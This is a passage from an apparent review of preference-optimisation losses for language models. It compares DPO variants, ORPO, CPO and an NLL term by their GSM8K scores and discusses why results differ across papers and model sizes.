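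Li's comparison did not include DPO-Shift, BDPO, reward calibration or gating. It also tested the 20 losses only on school-level mathematics, while most of the remedies were reported to help with other things. DPO-Shift did well when a judge model compared responses, gating mainly preserved log-probabilities, and CHES filtering increased refusals. The main exception is the NLL term, which added about 11 points on GSM8K in work by Pang and others. ORPO and CPO, the closest methods to it in Li's comparison, also scored above DPO, but by much less.

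Even scores on the same benchmark can be hard to compare across papers. After DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 83.9% of GSM8K problems in Li's tests and 34.7% in Chen and colleagues' tests. The training data differed, but Chen and colleagues got between 34% and 38% with every loss they tried on this model, so their prompting or scoring probably explains much of the difference.

At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT alone scored 54.4% on GSM8K, 5 points above DPO, which may help explain why ORPO did well. At 7 billion parameters, SFT scored 76.4%, more than 7 points below DPO. Losses that resemble SFT may therefore lose their advantage in larger models, but Li compared the 20 losses only at the smaller size.
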